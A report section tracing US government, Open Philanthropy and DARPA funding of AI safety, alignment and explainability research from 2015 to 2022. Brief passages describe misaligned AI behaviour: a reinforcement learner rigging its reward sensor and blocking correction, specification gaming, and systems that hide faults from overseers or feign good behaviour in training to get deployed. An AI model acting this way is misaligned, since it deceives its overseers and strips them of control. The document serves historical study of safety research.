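Other respondents thought the worry about superintelligence was misplaced. Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said that most AI researchers were sceptical of it. He also asked for funding to create a discipline of "AI Safety Engineering", and wanted AI systems to act on values aligned with those of their users. His requests for research overlapped a good deal with Bostrom's, although the two disagreed about the future.

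### The report of October 2016

On 12 October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, published the government's conclusions in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The council thought the main difficulty in safety was moving a system from the "closed world" of the laboratory to an "open world" where unpredictable things happen. It thought AI developers could learn from people who build aircraft, bridges and power plants, including how to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe.

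The council also linked safety to fairness. It wrote that in both, developers try to avoid unintended behaviour and to produce evidence that gives people justified confidence in the system. This extends the idea of assurance from crashes to discrimination. A funder who accepted this view could have put both subjects in one programme.

The council agreed with experts in industry that AI as capable as people in every respect was at least decades away. It concluded that fears about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy", because the right policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. In its view, the best preparation was to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety while investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

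This argument depends on whether solving today's problems also helps with the extreme ones. Engineers can learn something about unfamiliar inputs by testing a drone in fog, but probably little about a machine that avoids being switched off. FLI had allowed for this difference by accepting near-term projects only if they were likely to be an important first step. Under the council's reasoning, agencies had little reason to set up a separate programme on long-term safety.

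The council recommended that the government prioritize "basic and long-term AI research", but it used "long-term" to mean research that takes too long to pay off for companies to fund, which could be about almost anything in AI. MIRI nevertheless called the result "very promising", mainly because officials had acknowledged the debate about AI risk and recommended some research on it.

### The research plan

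A companion document, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), set out seven strategies for federally funded research. The fourth was to ensure the safety and security of AI systems. It gave four reasons why this is hard: complex environments, behaviour that emerges as a system learns, goals that don't match what the programmer intended, and unpredictable human users. It then called for more investment in five areas:

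- **Explainability and transparency:** a doctor, for example, needs a system's reasons to justify a diagnosis.
- **Trust:** systems should be reliable and have clear interfaces, and operators should know their limits.
- **Verification and validation:** engineers need new ways to check a system against its specification and its users' needs.
- **Security against attacks:** designers should protect systems from people who corrupt the training data or alter an object so that a camera misreads it.
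- **Long-term AI safety and value alignment:** researchers should prepare for systems that substantially rewrite their own software.

The plan named long-term safety and value alignment but gave them only two sentences. These called for research on software that checks whether a system still follows its designers' original goals, ways to confine a system during evaluation, value learning, and "value frameworks" that provably withstand self-modification. All but the first closely resemble long-term topics in FLI's agenda. The list omits shutdown, a central worry under the agenda's "control" heading. The nearest equivalent is in the plan's passage on trust, where the council wanted users to be able to recover control of a system.

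The council's references show that it drew on FLI's circle. It quoted FLI's open letter in its strategy on ethics and cited four works on AI safety, each with at least one author who had won an FLI grant. The grants can't have paid for all of this work, since one of the four dates from December 2014, before the grants. These researchers were already prominent in a small field, and officials looking for work on AI safety would have found them anyway.

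NSF's letter seems to have influenced the plan too. In the passage on verification, the council wrote that autonomous systems may need "self-assessment, self-diagnosis, and self-repair", nearly the same list as in the letter. Several of the same people were involved in the plan. Munoz-Avila helped to write, edit or review it. James Kurose, who had signed the letter, co-chaired the subcommittee responsible for it, and the director of the NSF division behind the letter co-chaired the task force. Launchbury of DARPA was also on the task force.

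Some of the safety strategy came from outside FLI and NSF. The council cited a March 2015 Defense Department presentation on autonomy for its four reasons why safety is hard, including mismatched goals. Military engineers may well have independently identified the problem that FLI called validity.

In October 2016, a single federal document contained nearly all the vocabularies in this report: explainability, verification, assurance, fairness and value alignment. Officials from NSF and DARPA had worked on it together, so the agencies' unfamiliarity with one another's terms can't explain why the funders' programmes later separated.

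### How the plan changed

The government updated the plan in 2019. It kept the seven strategies and added an eighth, on partnerships with industry, according to the *2016–2019 Progress Report* from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. The passage on long-term safety and value alignment stayed the same, word for word. The new material on safety mostly covered attacks, such as corrupting a system's training data or extracting private information from a trained model.

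The White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) rewrote the strategy and divided it into "Building Safe AI" and "Securing AI". It referred to "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence, a phrase absent from the 2016 passage. It also warned of specification gaming, in which a system meets its numerical targets without doing the task, as the vacuum cleaner does. The 2016 passage had listed four research topics, but the update listed dangers and said only that they needed more research.

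The word "aligned" had also acquired a second meaning. In its strategy on ethics, the White House called for "values-aligned" systems, meaning systems designed with values such as privacy, accessibility and accountability in mind. Alignment in Open Philanthropy's sense doesn't depend on any particular values.

### What money followed

The plan had no budget. The National Science and Technology Council stated that the plan set objectives for the government as a whole and did not define research agendas for individual agencies, which could pursue their own priorities within their own budgets. Federal agencies spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research and development in 2015, more than 160 times the total for FLI's 37 projects.

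NSF's *Smart and Autonomous Systems* programme is the clearest candidate for money that followed its letter. The Computing Community Consortium (2016), a body that helps computer scientists plan research, publicised the programme in November 2016. NSF offered about $16.5 million for 25 to 40 projects. It wanted machines that recognise their limitations, diagnose and repair their own faults, and take ethical rules into account. One example was a drone that turns off its camera when it points into a private home. NSF expected project budgets to start at $350,000, slightly more than FLI's largest grant for a research project, which went to Russell.

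Much of this repeats the 2015 letter, but the letter may not have been the cause. The Computing Community Consortium had commissioned papers on the future of autonomous systems in May 2015, three months before the letter, so interest was already growing. The programme was also narrower, because NSF accepted only research on physical systems, such as robots and sensor networks, and ruled out work relevant only to software. MIRI's studies of logical reasoning would not have qualified, and a value-learning project would have had to involve a robot or some other machine. The 2018 version of NSF's *Smart and Autonomous Systems* offered less money per project and concentrated on machines that can handle unexpected situations.

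The long-term part of the plan is harder to link to any funding. In the 2019 update, officials listed what agencies had started since 2016 in support of the safety strategy. The list included guidance on automated vehicles, two IARPA programmes on the security of AI and a DARPA programme on resisting deception. None of the listed work was about value learning, confinement or self-modifying systems. But the list left out DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, so it doesn't prove that agencies started nothing on these subjects. Researchers working on them could still get federal support, as the acknowledgements by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show.

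## Open Philanthropy's grants, 2015 to 2022

The federal research plan of October 2016 named value alignment as a research subject but included no funding for it. Two months earlier, Open Philanthropy had given Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley $5.6 million to work on it. Unlike the government, Open Philanthropy's staff had come to the subject by asking which problems could matter most to humanity and then looking for people willing to work on them.

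### How AI risk became a priority

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, was sceptical of the arguments about AI risk for years. By his own account in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he first heard them in 2007 and published a long criticism of MIRI in 2012. Hardly any relevant experts endorsed MIRI's views, so he assumed that experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to give. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked in machine learning. He gathered that their colleagues had no particular reason to dismiss the subject, but mostly weren't interested or feared looking unserious. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), but Russell agreed with its central worry, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak.

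He concluded that no academic field had real expertise on these risks, so computer scientists' silence wasn't evidence against the risks. NSF would have found it hard to act on that conclusion, because merit review depends on a field of experts. Open Philanthropy could act on it, but had no obvious outside body to check its judgement.

Open Philanthropy's staff published a brief first investigation, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in 2015. They worried that people might use powerful AI as a weapon or for social control, and that a capable system might escape control while pursuing a badly chosen goal. One of their examples, borrowed from Bostrom, was a factory AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, which turns first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips.

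Open Philanthropy's staff listed only Elon Musk and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) as funders in this area. They named no government body, although they had read FLI's research agenda, which cites two DARPA programmes. The research they had in mind was fairly similar to the government's. Two advisers, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, suggested work on systems that learn values, know when they are likely to be wrong, give understandable reasons, cope with new conditions and have better user interfaces. NSF asked for measures of uncertainty in its letter the same year, and DARPA soon built a programme around understandable reasons. Open Philanthropy probably counted only money given specifically to reduce these risks.

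### The case of May 2016

Karnofsky made AI risk a major priority for Open Philanthropy in a May 2016 post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He judged the cause by the organization's three criteria for choosing causes: importance, neglectedness and tractability.

The importance came mostly from transformative AI, meaning AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky was moderately confident that the chance of it arriving within 20 years was 10 per cent or more, and very confident that it was at least 1 per cent. He then compared causes by expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Other things being equal, a cause with a 10 per cent chance of mattering has a higher expected value than a certain one if its stakes are more than ten times as large. At 1 per cent, they would have to be more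 than a hundred times as large, so a lot depends on how bad the worst outcomes could be. Karnofsky thought they could be bad enough to more than make up for the low probability.

For the same reason, he wanted to concentrate on the risks with the highest stakes, which he took to be misuse of transformative AI and accidents involving it. He ranked unemployment and inequality lower because they would probably develop gradually, were less likely to become a global catastrophe and already received more attention. He did not think the AI systems of 2016 posed the main risks. A funder with these views could pay for research on existing systems, but only to prepare for later ones.

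On neglectedness, Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on Musk's scale, and Musk was now concentrating on OpenAI, an AI laboratory founded in 2015. Some government funders were interested but appeared to "operate under heavy constraints". He did not name the constraints, but one guess is that they included NSF's need for reviewers from an established field and DARPA's need for milestones. He also noted that few people at the organisations working on AI risk had much experience of mainstream AI research. Open Philanthropy had made hardly any AI grants by then, so its money can't have caused this lack of experience.

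Tractability had been his biggest doubt. He used to think that by the time transformative AI arrived, its designers would be using such different methods that early safety work would be irrelevant. The objection is weaker if transformative AI might be only 20 years away. Conversations with researchers had also persuaded him that there were useful problems to work on, whatever the timing. He listed:

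- value learning
- reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, that don't seize control of the reward, cause far-reaching side effects or exploit mistakes in how designers specified it
- reliable and usable machine learning, including transparency and the ability to withstand or detect unfamiliar inputs
- formal specification and verification of deep learning and other AI systems
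- a better theory of which properties powerful systems should have
- problems connected with Paul Christiano's approach to human oversight

Karnofsky explained the second item with the example of a program that learns to play Atari games and receives the score as its reward. The program can raise its score only by playing well. A more capable system, with access to more than a game, could alter the sensor that reports its reward so that it always shows the maximum, and then stop anyone from changing it back. This would be a formally correct solution to the task, but not one anybody wants. Tests might miss the problem because the system would behave normally until it was capable enough to find this solution. Karnofsky later added a link to a June 2016 paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", for more detail.

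The list also includes transparency and formal verification, so in 2016 Open Philanthropy was interested in the subjects of both DARPA programmes, and it differed from DARPA more in its reasons than in its choice of subjects.

Karnofsky feared that he was in an "echo chamber", in which his closest advisers and the effective altruism movement reinforced his views, but he didn't consider this a decisive objection. His staff had requested conversations with 35 AI researchers they didn't already know well, making a particular effort to find critics, and had held 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected. But a few prominent researchers who seemed likely to be sceptical declined to talk, and most of those who did talk hadn't spent much time on the question. The shortage of strong sceptics is therefore only mildly reassuring, since people who haven't thought hard about a subject may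 well be polite about it to a possible funder.

### A centre at Berkeley

On 29 August 2016, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced its launch grant of $5,555,550 over five years. Russell led the centre with seven colleagues at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan, two of whom, Bart Selman and Michael Wellman, had also led FLI projects. Proposed topics included how to learn human values from text and video as well as demonstrations, and how to give a machine a goal that involves words like "health", which nobody can fully define.

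Open Philanthropy mainly aimed to build the field of AI safety. Its study of how philanthropists had built earlier fields suggested that those who succeeded had very often founded academic centres. A centre at a major university would give students somewhere to learn the subject and make it a more respectable part of computer science. Staff also thought Russell was more focused on the risks from AI than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority.

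Russell already had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. He had also applied to NSF for roughly $7 million to $10 million, so the best-known academic in value alignment evidently thought a government agency might give him more money than Open Philanthropy did. NSF's decision was many months away, and Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for it.

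Staff gave the centre a 50 per cent chance of success, which they defined as spending at least $2 million a year two years later and having a reasonably good reputation by then with at least one of Open Philanthropy's advisers. They renewed the grant in January 2021 for another five years, with support worth $11,955,246 after a later adjustment, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*.

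### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI, $500,000 for one year, also dates from August 2016. MIRI (2016) described it as the largest grant it had ever received. In a long and unusually frank assessment that accompanied the grant, Open Philanthropy expressed "strong reservations" about the research it was funding.

MIRI's main research agenda, Agent Foundations, was a mathematical study of how a highly reliable reasoning machine would work. MIRI picked five of its best recent results for review. Four were about logical uncertainty, meaning how to assign sensible probabilities to statements that a machine could settle by calculation given enough time. Before calculating the billionth digit of pi, for instance, a machine might reasonably give each of the ten possible digits a 10 per cent probability. The fifth result was about machines that reason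 about programs like themselves.

Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each of the four papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed them. MIRI hadn't yet written up the remaining result, on "logical induction", so it presented that result in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

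The reviewers generally found the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive, although one paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, impressed its outside reviewer. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to one to three years' work by "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student". Its advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, which was close to the scenario that had made Karnofsky treat the subject as urgent.

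MIRI had predicted the poor reviews. It expected them whether or not it had made progress, because reviewers wouldn't have time for enough discussion. If that was true, Open Philanthropy couldn't use the reviews to distinguish good work from bad. It had no better method to offer, and it acknowledged that few people were clearly qualified to judge the work.

Staff therefore decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let it hire four to six more researchers. They still gave it $500,000, for several reasons. They might be wrong about the research, and MIRI was unlikely to raise much money from traditional sources. MIRI had also described the value alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was paying attention, and had put a lot of staff time into the review. But Open Philanthropy's staff thought MIRI's undiplomatic style had made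 some mainstream researchers reluctant to work on the subject because they feared being associated with MIRI. If so, MIRI had helped to separate the research communities years before Open Philanthropy funded either side.

A year later, MIRI received $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy said the main reason was a very positive review of the logical induction work by a machine-learning researcher it considered outstanding but didn't name. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had some real chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made more grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

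Such an increase is consistent with Open Philanthropy's willingness to back long shots, even though one favourable opinion seems a weak basis for it after so many lukewarm ones. An investor in long shots looks for one well-informed enthusiast rather than a good average score. MIRI received a further $2,652,500 in 2019 and $7,703,750 in 2020, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. That brought the total to about $14.6 million.

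### OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years, more than four times the total for FLI's 37 projects. OpenAI had originally asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with this larger proposal. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, was to oversee its safety and governance work.

Open Philanthropy (2017) justified the grant more by the partnership than by the research it would fund. It reasoned that if transformative AI came within 20 years, a leading AI laboratory would probably have far more influence than any organisation that worked only on risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research and analysis of future policy problems. Staff also expected a leading laboratory to make safety work more respectable and offer careers to people who wanted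 to do it.

Benjamin Ross Hoffman, a blogger and former GiveWell employee, criticised the price in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). In the comments, he considered a simpler explanation, that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend $30 million on AI and nobody else could absorb so much. He said that anyone who believed this would have to disbelieve the published reasoning, which gave the partnership as the main reason for the grant. Open Philanthropy had expected the size of the grant to surprise readers. It wrote that explaining its full thinking would be "prohibitively difficult", but that it was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of very large impact. It also preferred not to provide too much of any one organisation's income, and OpenAI had other large donors.

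A more personal objection concerned the advisers' independence. Amodei and Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, worked as researchers at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this when it published the grant, but disclosure doesn't make the advice independent. Staff had said that they relied largely on their technical advisers' views when they picked OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as the best candidates for a partnership.

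Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would become very important. Whether Karnofsky's board seat made OpenAI safer is much harder to judge, because outsiders can't know what the board would have decided without him.

### Professors and their students

The grants to university groups were smaller and came closest to what NSF might have funded.

| Lead researchers | Date | Amount | First subject |
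|---|---|---|---|
| Percy Liang, Stanford | May 2017 | $1,337,600 over four years | Resistance to attacks, verification, uncertainty, instructions in ordinary language |
| Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, Mila (Montreal) | July 2017 | $2,400,000 over four years | Left largely open |
| Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, Berkeley | October 2017 | $1,450,016 over four years | Robots with badly specified objectives |
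| Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar, Berkeley | November 2018 | $1,145,000 over three years | Robustness and interpretability |

Liang had also received an FLI grant. FLI's grants often didn't cover one graduate student, but Liang now had $320,000 to $350,000 a year, enough for about three students and a fifth of his own research time. According to Open Philanthropy, two advisers reviewed his proposal and recommended it, though they disagreed with him and with each other about parts of it. Staff preferred to keep discussing these differences rather than settle on a fixed plan. Liang had already changed Dewey's mind about one line of research that Dewey had doubted.

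Mila, a leading academic deep-learning laboratory, received its grant on similar terms. Many of the most talented machine-learning researchers passed through Bengio's group, and Open Philanthropy (2017) hoped to reach them early in their careers. Some advisers had reservations about Bengio's plans. Staff let him choose his own projects, but said they would probably not renew the grant if he spent half or more of the money on research they found unpromising. This condition was looser than a DARPA milestone, but it gave Bengio a reason to learn what the funder considered promising.

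Levine and Dragan's proposal, *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety*, addressed carelessly specified objectives, which FLI's agenda would have classed as a validity problem. Open Philanthropy let them change direction during the grant. The Berkeley grant to Abbeel and Tamar was for work on generative models, which learn to produce new examples similar to their training data, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)*. Steinhardt, one of the four advisers in the MIRI review, later became a professor at Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy gave him $1,111,000 for students to work on robustness and value learning.

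Dewey explained this way of working in a 2017 talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. The problems that interested Open Philanthropy were "a little bit unusual" and hard to communicate, so its staff talked at length with professors and students before and after making grants. They also held a workshop for current and possible grantees. Dewey reported that the academics quickly took up the problems, with ideas that stayed close to their earlier fields but approached them from an angle nearer to alignment. This suggests that the funder changed how researchers framed their work more than what they worked on, though Dewey was not a neutral observer and gave no examples.

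Open Philanthropy also paid PhD students directly. In 2018 it chose seven fellows from more than 180 applicants, on criteria that included interest in making AI's "long-term, large-scale impacts" a central focus of their research. NSF's two criteria, by contrast, don't require a view on the long term. Good Ventures listed eight more fellows in *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*, and Open Philanthropy added ten in 2020. It took only four of 397 applicants in 2021 and chose eleven students in 2022, by which point the programme had supported 40 people at an estimated cost of $8.7 million.

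### A think tank and a new laboratory

In 2017 Dewey admitted that Open Philanthropy didn't know how to build a field of AI strategy, because no academic discipline contained people with the right mix of skills. Its largest attempt to build one was a January 2019 grant of $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank at Georgetown University that studies AI and national security. The center's founding director, Jason Matheny, had previously run IARPA, so at least in policy, people moved between government and philanthropically funded work.

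Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, received about $20 million in 2021 and 2022 for experiments on alignment. In an early project, its researchers tried to train a language model never to continue a story with somebody getting hurt, even when people tried to make it do so. They called their aim "high-stakes reliability", a phrase that would also have suited a DARPA programme.

### The 2021 call for alignment research

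Until 2021, Open Philanthropy had mostly found its academic grantees through conversation. It then issued an open call, *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, for work on deep learning. Anyone could apply by 10 January 2022 for up to $1 million over two years. Open Philanthropy had first posted a draft of the call for comment on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, but warned that it was unlikely to add or remove research directions.

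Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, who ran the call, defined alignment as the problem of creating systems more capable than their designers that "robustly try to do what their designers intended". They feared that such systems would acquire undesirable objectives and seek power in order to pursue them, until people lost most or all influence over the future. One possible safeguard is to have people judge a system's behaviour and reward it accordingly. Beckstead and Bergal described four ways this could fail. Suppose people are training a system to write software:

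- The program is too long or complex for them to judge, so they reward work that only looks right.
- The system learns what they check, and deliberately hides faults from them.
- It behaves well in training, but in an unfamiliar situation it uses its skills to pursue the wrong objective.
- It already has the wrong objective, and behaves well in training so that people will put it into service.

Applicants had to choose one of four research directions. The first was to measure and forecast these risks, including abilities that appear unexpectedly as models grow. In *Measuring and forecasting risks*, Steinhardt argued that measurements would let people compare models and hold them to safety standards. The second was to improve human feedback on tasks that are too difficult or expensive for people to judge directly. In Open Philanthropy's description of this direction, Ajeya Cotra gave the example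 of a model trained to maximise quarterly profits that learns that stealing is the easiest way to do it.

The third direction was interpretability. Olah, another adviser from the MIRI review, wanted researchers to "reverse engineer" trained networks into algorithms that people can understand, so that auditors could catch problems nobody had anticipated. The fourth was truthful and honest AI. A truthful system avoids making false statements, and an honest one accurately reports what it believes. A system that repeats an error it believes from its training data is therefore honest but not truthful.

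Proposals were two to five pages long and mostly covered the research plan and the hoped-for result, but applicants also had to explain how the result would reduce the chance of power-seeking AI taking control. Beckstead and Bergal promised to examine these explanations critically. The funder was clearly asking researchers to make its own argument, but it had taken much of its wording from researchers, since Steinhardt and Olah each wrote the description of a research direction. Russell may have influenced NSF's 2015 letter in much the same way.

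Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists 24 recipients and a total of $16,604,737, later increased from $15,700,072. Eight recipients worked on truthful AI, seven on human feedback, six on interpretability and only two on measuring risks. The other grant was outside these four directions. All but one of the 24 worked at universities or similar academic institutes. The recipients included Wellman and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose earlier work FLI had supported, and professors better known for research on language, vision and statistics.

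The complaint that Open Philanthropy funded its own social circle applies less to this list, because few of these professors belonged to that circle. The complaint still has some merit for other grants. In 2022, Open Philanthropy gave $175,000 to Dewey, its former programme officer for AI risk, for a website about the dangers of AI and proposals for safety experiments. Karnofsky had presented such closeness as a strength in 2016, since many of the people who had thought longest about the risks belonged to the effective altruism movement. That defence was fair for the early years but became weaker as the field grew and more people outside the movement could judge the work.

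### From accidents to alignment

Open Philanthropy's vocabulary changed gradually between 2015 and 2021. In 2015 its staff wanted AI to be robust, predictable and aligned with its goals. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote mainly of "accident risks", a term familiar to safety engineers. By 2017 Dewey preferred "misalignment risks" and divided the research into reward learning and reliability. He used the example of a panda photograph altered so that a network would misidentify it. He considered this a simple case of misalignment because the network wasn't doing what its operators wanted.

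The panda would no longer be a good example under the 2021 definition. Because that definition uses the word "try", alignment depends on what a system aims to do, and a network that misreads a photograph may just be inaccurate. Likewise, a drone that crashes while landing in fog has had an accident, but it isn't misaligned if it was trying to land safely. Karnofsky's "accident risks" covered both pursuing wrong goals and failing to notice a changed situation, while the 2021 call was mostly about wrong goals.

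The research directions narrowed too. Transparency, from the 2016 list, became interpretability, and value learning partly continued in the work on human feedback. The four directions didn't include formal verification, which was on the 2016 list and in Liang's 2017 proposal. They also left out robustness, although Open Philanthropy made separate grants for it in 2021. In 2017, Open Philanthropy wanted to establish "AI safety research" as a field. When it later renewed Liang's funding with $1.5 million over three years, it hoped to build a pipeline of young researchers "to work on AI alignment".

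Beckstead and Bergal warned that their account of the risks might not represent Open Philanthropy as a whole, and Coefficient Giving later wrote that it had no institutional view on AI. Open Philanthropy also kept some of its older vocabulary. After more than 240 grants and $370 million, the programme's web page, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, still described its technical aim as reducing "the risk of accidents". In 2025, Open Philanthropy offered roughly $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas, and the first category on its list was adversarial machine learning, the topic of Dewey's panda example.

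## DARPA's Explainable AI programme

In August 2016, the same month Open Philanthropy funded Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, DARPA called for research on explainable AI. It wanted to help analysts and drone operators decide when to trust the AI systems they would soon use.

### The analyst and the operator

Early AI programs reasoned in logical steps, so they could list those steps as an explanation, but they were expensive to build and often failed in real conditions. Trained models worked better, but people couldn't follow their reasoning. DARPA's 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gives two examples of people with this problem.

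The first user is an intelligence analyst whose software searches large amounts of video and other data and recommends items to investigate. Many of these items are false alarms, and the software may become less accurate as conditions change. The analyst has to decide which items to pursue and which to report. The second user is an operator who tests an autonomous system, such as a drone, and decides which missions to give it. Conditions in the field often differ from those the designers planned for, so the operator can't rely only on a good record in earlier tests.

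DARPA wanted such users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The word "appropriately" matters because a convincing explanation can do harm, for example by persuading an analyst to believe a false alarm.

David Gunning, the programme manager, and David Aha, who led the evaluation, described the programme's first results in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019). They wrote that DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it was interested in the psychology of the people who receive explanations.

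The programme was also meant for civilian use. In an interview for TechTalks' *Inside DARPA’s effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019), Gunning said DARPA likes to work on technologies that benefit everybody, though the defence needs were significant. The article's own examples were a doctor given a treatment recommendation and a judge given a prediction about reoffending.

### Money and teams

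DARPA formulated the programme in 2015, according to XAITK, the website for the programme's software toolkit. That is late enough for the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) grants to have influenced it, although Open Philanthropy had no specific evidence that they did. On 11 August 2016, the day after issuing its call for proposals, DARPA held a meeting for applicants. In his slides for the meeting, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) expected about 8 to 12 development teams, each receiving roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year. Each of these teams needed experts in both machine learning and human-computer interaction. One more team would study the psychology of explanation.

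Research began in May 2017 and ended in 2021. DARPA funded it through contracts and similar agreements, and ruled out grants. Teams had to report every month, host a visit from DARPA at least once a year and hand over their software at the end. They had more freedom in their methods. DARPA suggested three strategies: changing deep networks so that they learn explainable features, using models that people can read from the start, and building a simpler model of a network's behaviour. Applicants could also propose something completely different.

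DARPA (2019) put the programme's budget at $17.4 million for the 2018 fiscal year and $18.8 million for 2019, and requested $26.1 million for 2020. The three-year total of $62.3 million is about nine times the total for FLI's 37 projects. Charles River Analytics alone had a four-year contract worth close to $8 million, more than all 37 projects together. The psychology work was cheaper. Michigan Tech's *Shane Mueller Awarded DARPA Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Grant* (2017) gives $808,450 over four years for one member of the psychology team.

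DARPA set two problem areas. In data analysis, a system classifies events in images, video and text. In autonomy, it learns by trial and error how to control a simulated machine. The 11 development teams divided up as follows:

| Lead organisation | Problem area | Main approach |
|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | Both | Networks that produce explanations, partly based on what the user believes |
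| Charles River Analytics | Both | Experiments to find which concepts cause a network's output |
| University of California, Los Angeles | Both | Structured models of scenes, causes and goals |
| Oregon State University | Autonomy | Explanations for people who test game-playing systems |
| PARC | Autonomy | Terms that a simulated drone and its user share |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Autonomy | Explainable reinforcement learning |
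| SRI International | Data analysis | Answers accompanied by visual evidence |
| Raytheon BBN | Data analysis | Labels for a network's internal units |
| University of Texas at Dallas | Data analysis | Logical models that users can inspect and correct |
| Texas A&M University | Data analysis | Simple models that mimic networks |
| Rutgers University | Data analysis | Examples that teach users what a model has learned |

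Carnegie Mellon's team worked partly on turning robots' behaviour logs into ordinary language, much as Manuela Veloso, also at Carnegie Mellon, had proposed to FLI. Matt Turek later took over from Gunning as manager, so this programme continued after Gunning left.

### Heat maps

In one of DARPA's examples, a network labels an image as showing two trucks loading cargo. A heat map shows which parts of the image most affected this output. The simplest way to make one is to cover each small patch of the image in turn, run the network again, and colour the patch by how far the score for "loading" falls.

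Raytheon BBN's team used a faster method, gradient-weighted class activation mapping. Inside an image network are grids of numbers called feature maps, and each map records where some pattern appears in the image. The program calculates how much the score would rise if the values in one map rose slightly, and averages this over the whole map to get the map's weight, w. The heat at each position is then the weighted sum of the maps' values, A, with negative sums replaced by zero:

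heat = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

Suppose a map that responds to wheels has a weight of 0.5 and a map that responds to sky has a weight of −0.25. At a position where the wheel value is 3 and the sky value is 2, the heat is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. If the wheel value is 0 and the sky value is 4, the sum is −1, so the program leaves that position blank.

Berkeley's team also used this kind of evidence to correct a network's mistakes. The team's technique, Guided Zoom, compares the evidence behind a new answer with the evidence the network used in training. Turek reports in his July 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, that accuracy rose from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on photographs of birds, from 86.9 to 88.3 per cent on dogs and from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent on aircraft. These small gains are some evidence against DARPA's starting assumption that more accurate models are less explainable. DARPA had illustrated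 that assumption with a chart labelled "notional", meaning it didn't plot real measurements.

The main technical criticism of heat maps is that they can misrepresent the network. For example, a network might give a score of 1 if it sees wheels or cargo, and 0 if it sees neither. When both are in the image, covering just one of them leaves the score at 1, so the heat map is blank even though the score depends entirely on them. The faster method fails too, because a slight change in either pattern has no effect on the score.

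One remedy is to cover many random parts of the image at once. If each object is hidden half the time, the average score is 1 when the wheels are visible and 0.5 when they are hidden, which shows that the wheels affect the score. The same is true of the cargo. But this takes many more runs, and the partly covered images are unlike anything in the network's training data.

Users can't tell whether a map is faithful by looking at it, because a map that highlights the trucks looks right whether or not the network relied on them. Engineers can test a mapping method by replacing the network's trained weights with random numbers and drawing the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned. Even a faithful map shows only where the network found its evidence, so an analyst who sees the trucks highlighted still doesn't know whether the network responded to their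 shape, colour or spacing.

### Labels for internal units

Network dissection tries to answer that question by finding out what each unit inside a network responds to. Researchers start with a collection of images in which people have marked every wheel, window, tree and so on. They run the network on all of them and record where each unit is most active, for example in the top 0.5 per cent of its values. Then they compare those areas with the marked areas for each concept:

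overlap = pixels in both areas ÷ pixels in either area

Suppose a unit is highly active on 1,000 pixels, people have marked 1,500 pixels as wheels, and 500 pixels are in both groups. The two areas together cover 2,000 pixels, so the overlap score is 500 divided by 2,000, or 0.25. If that score is above a chosen minimum and no other concept scores higher, the researchers label the unit "wheel".

Raytheon BBN's team, which included researchers from MIT, planned to turn such labels into sentences. Its system might answer that an object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars. This method is among the closest in the programme to the interpretability research that Open Philanthropy later funded.

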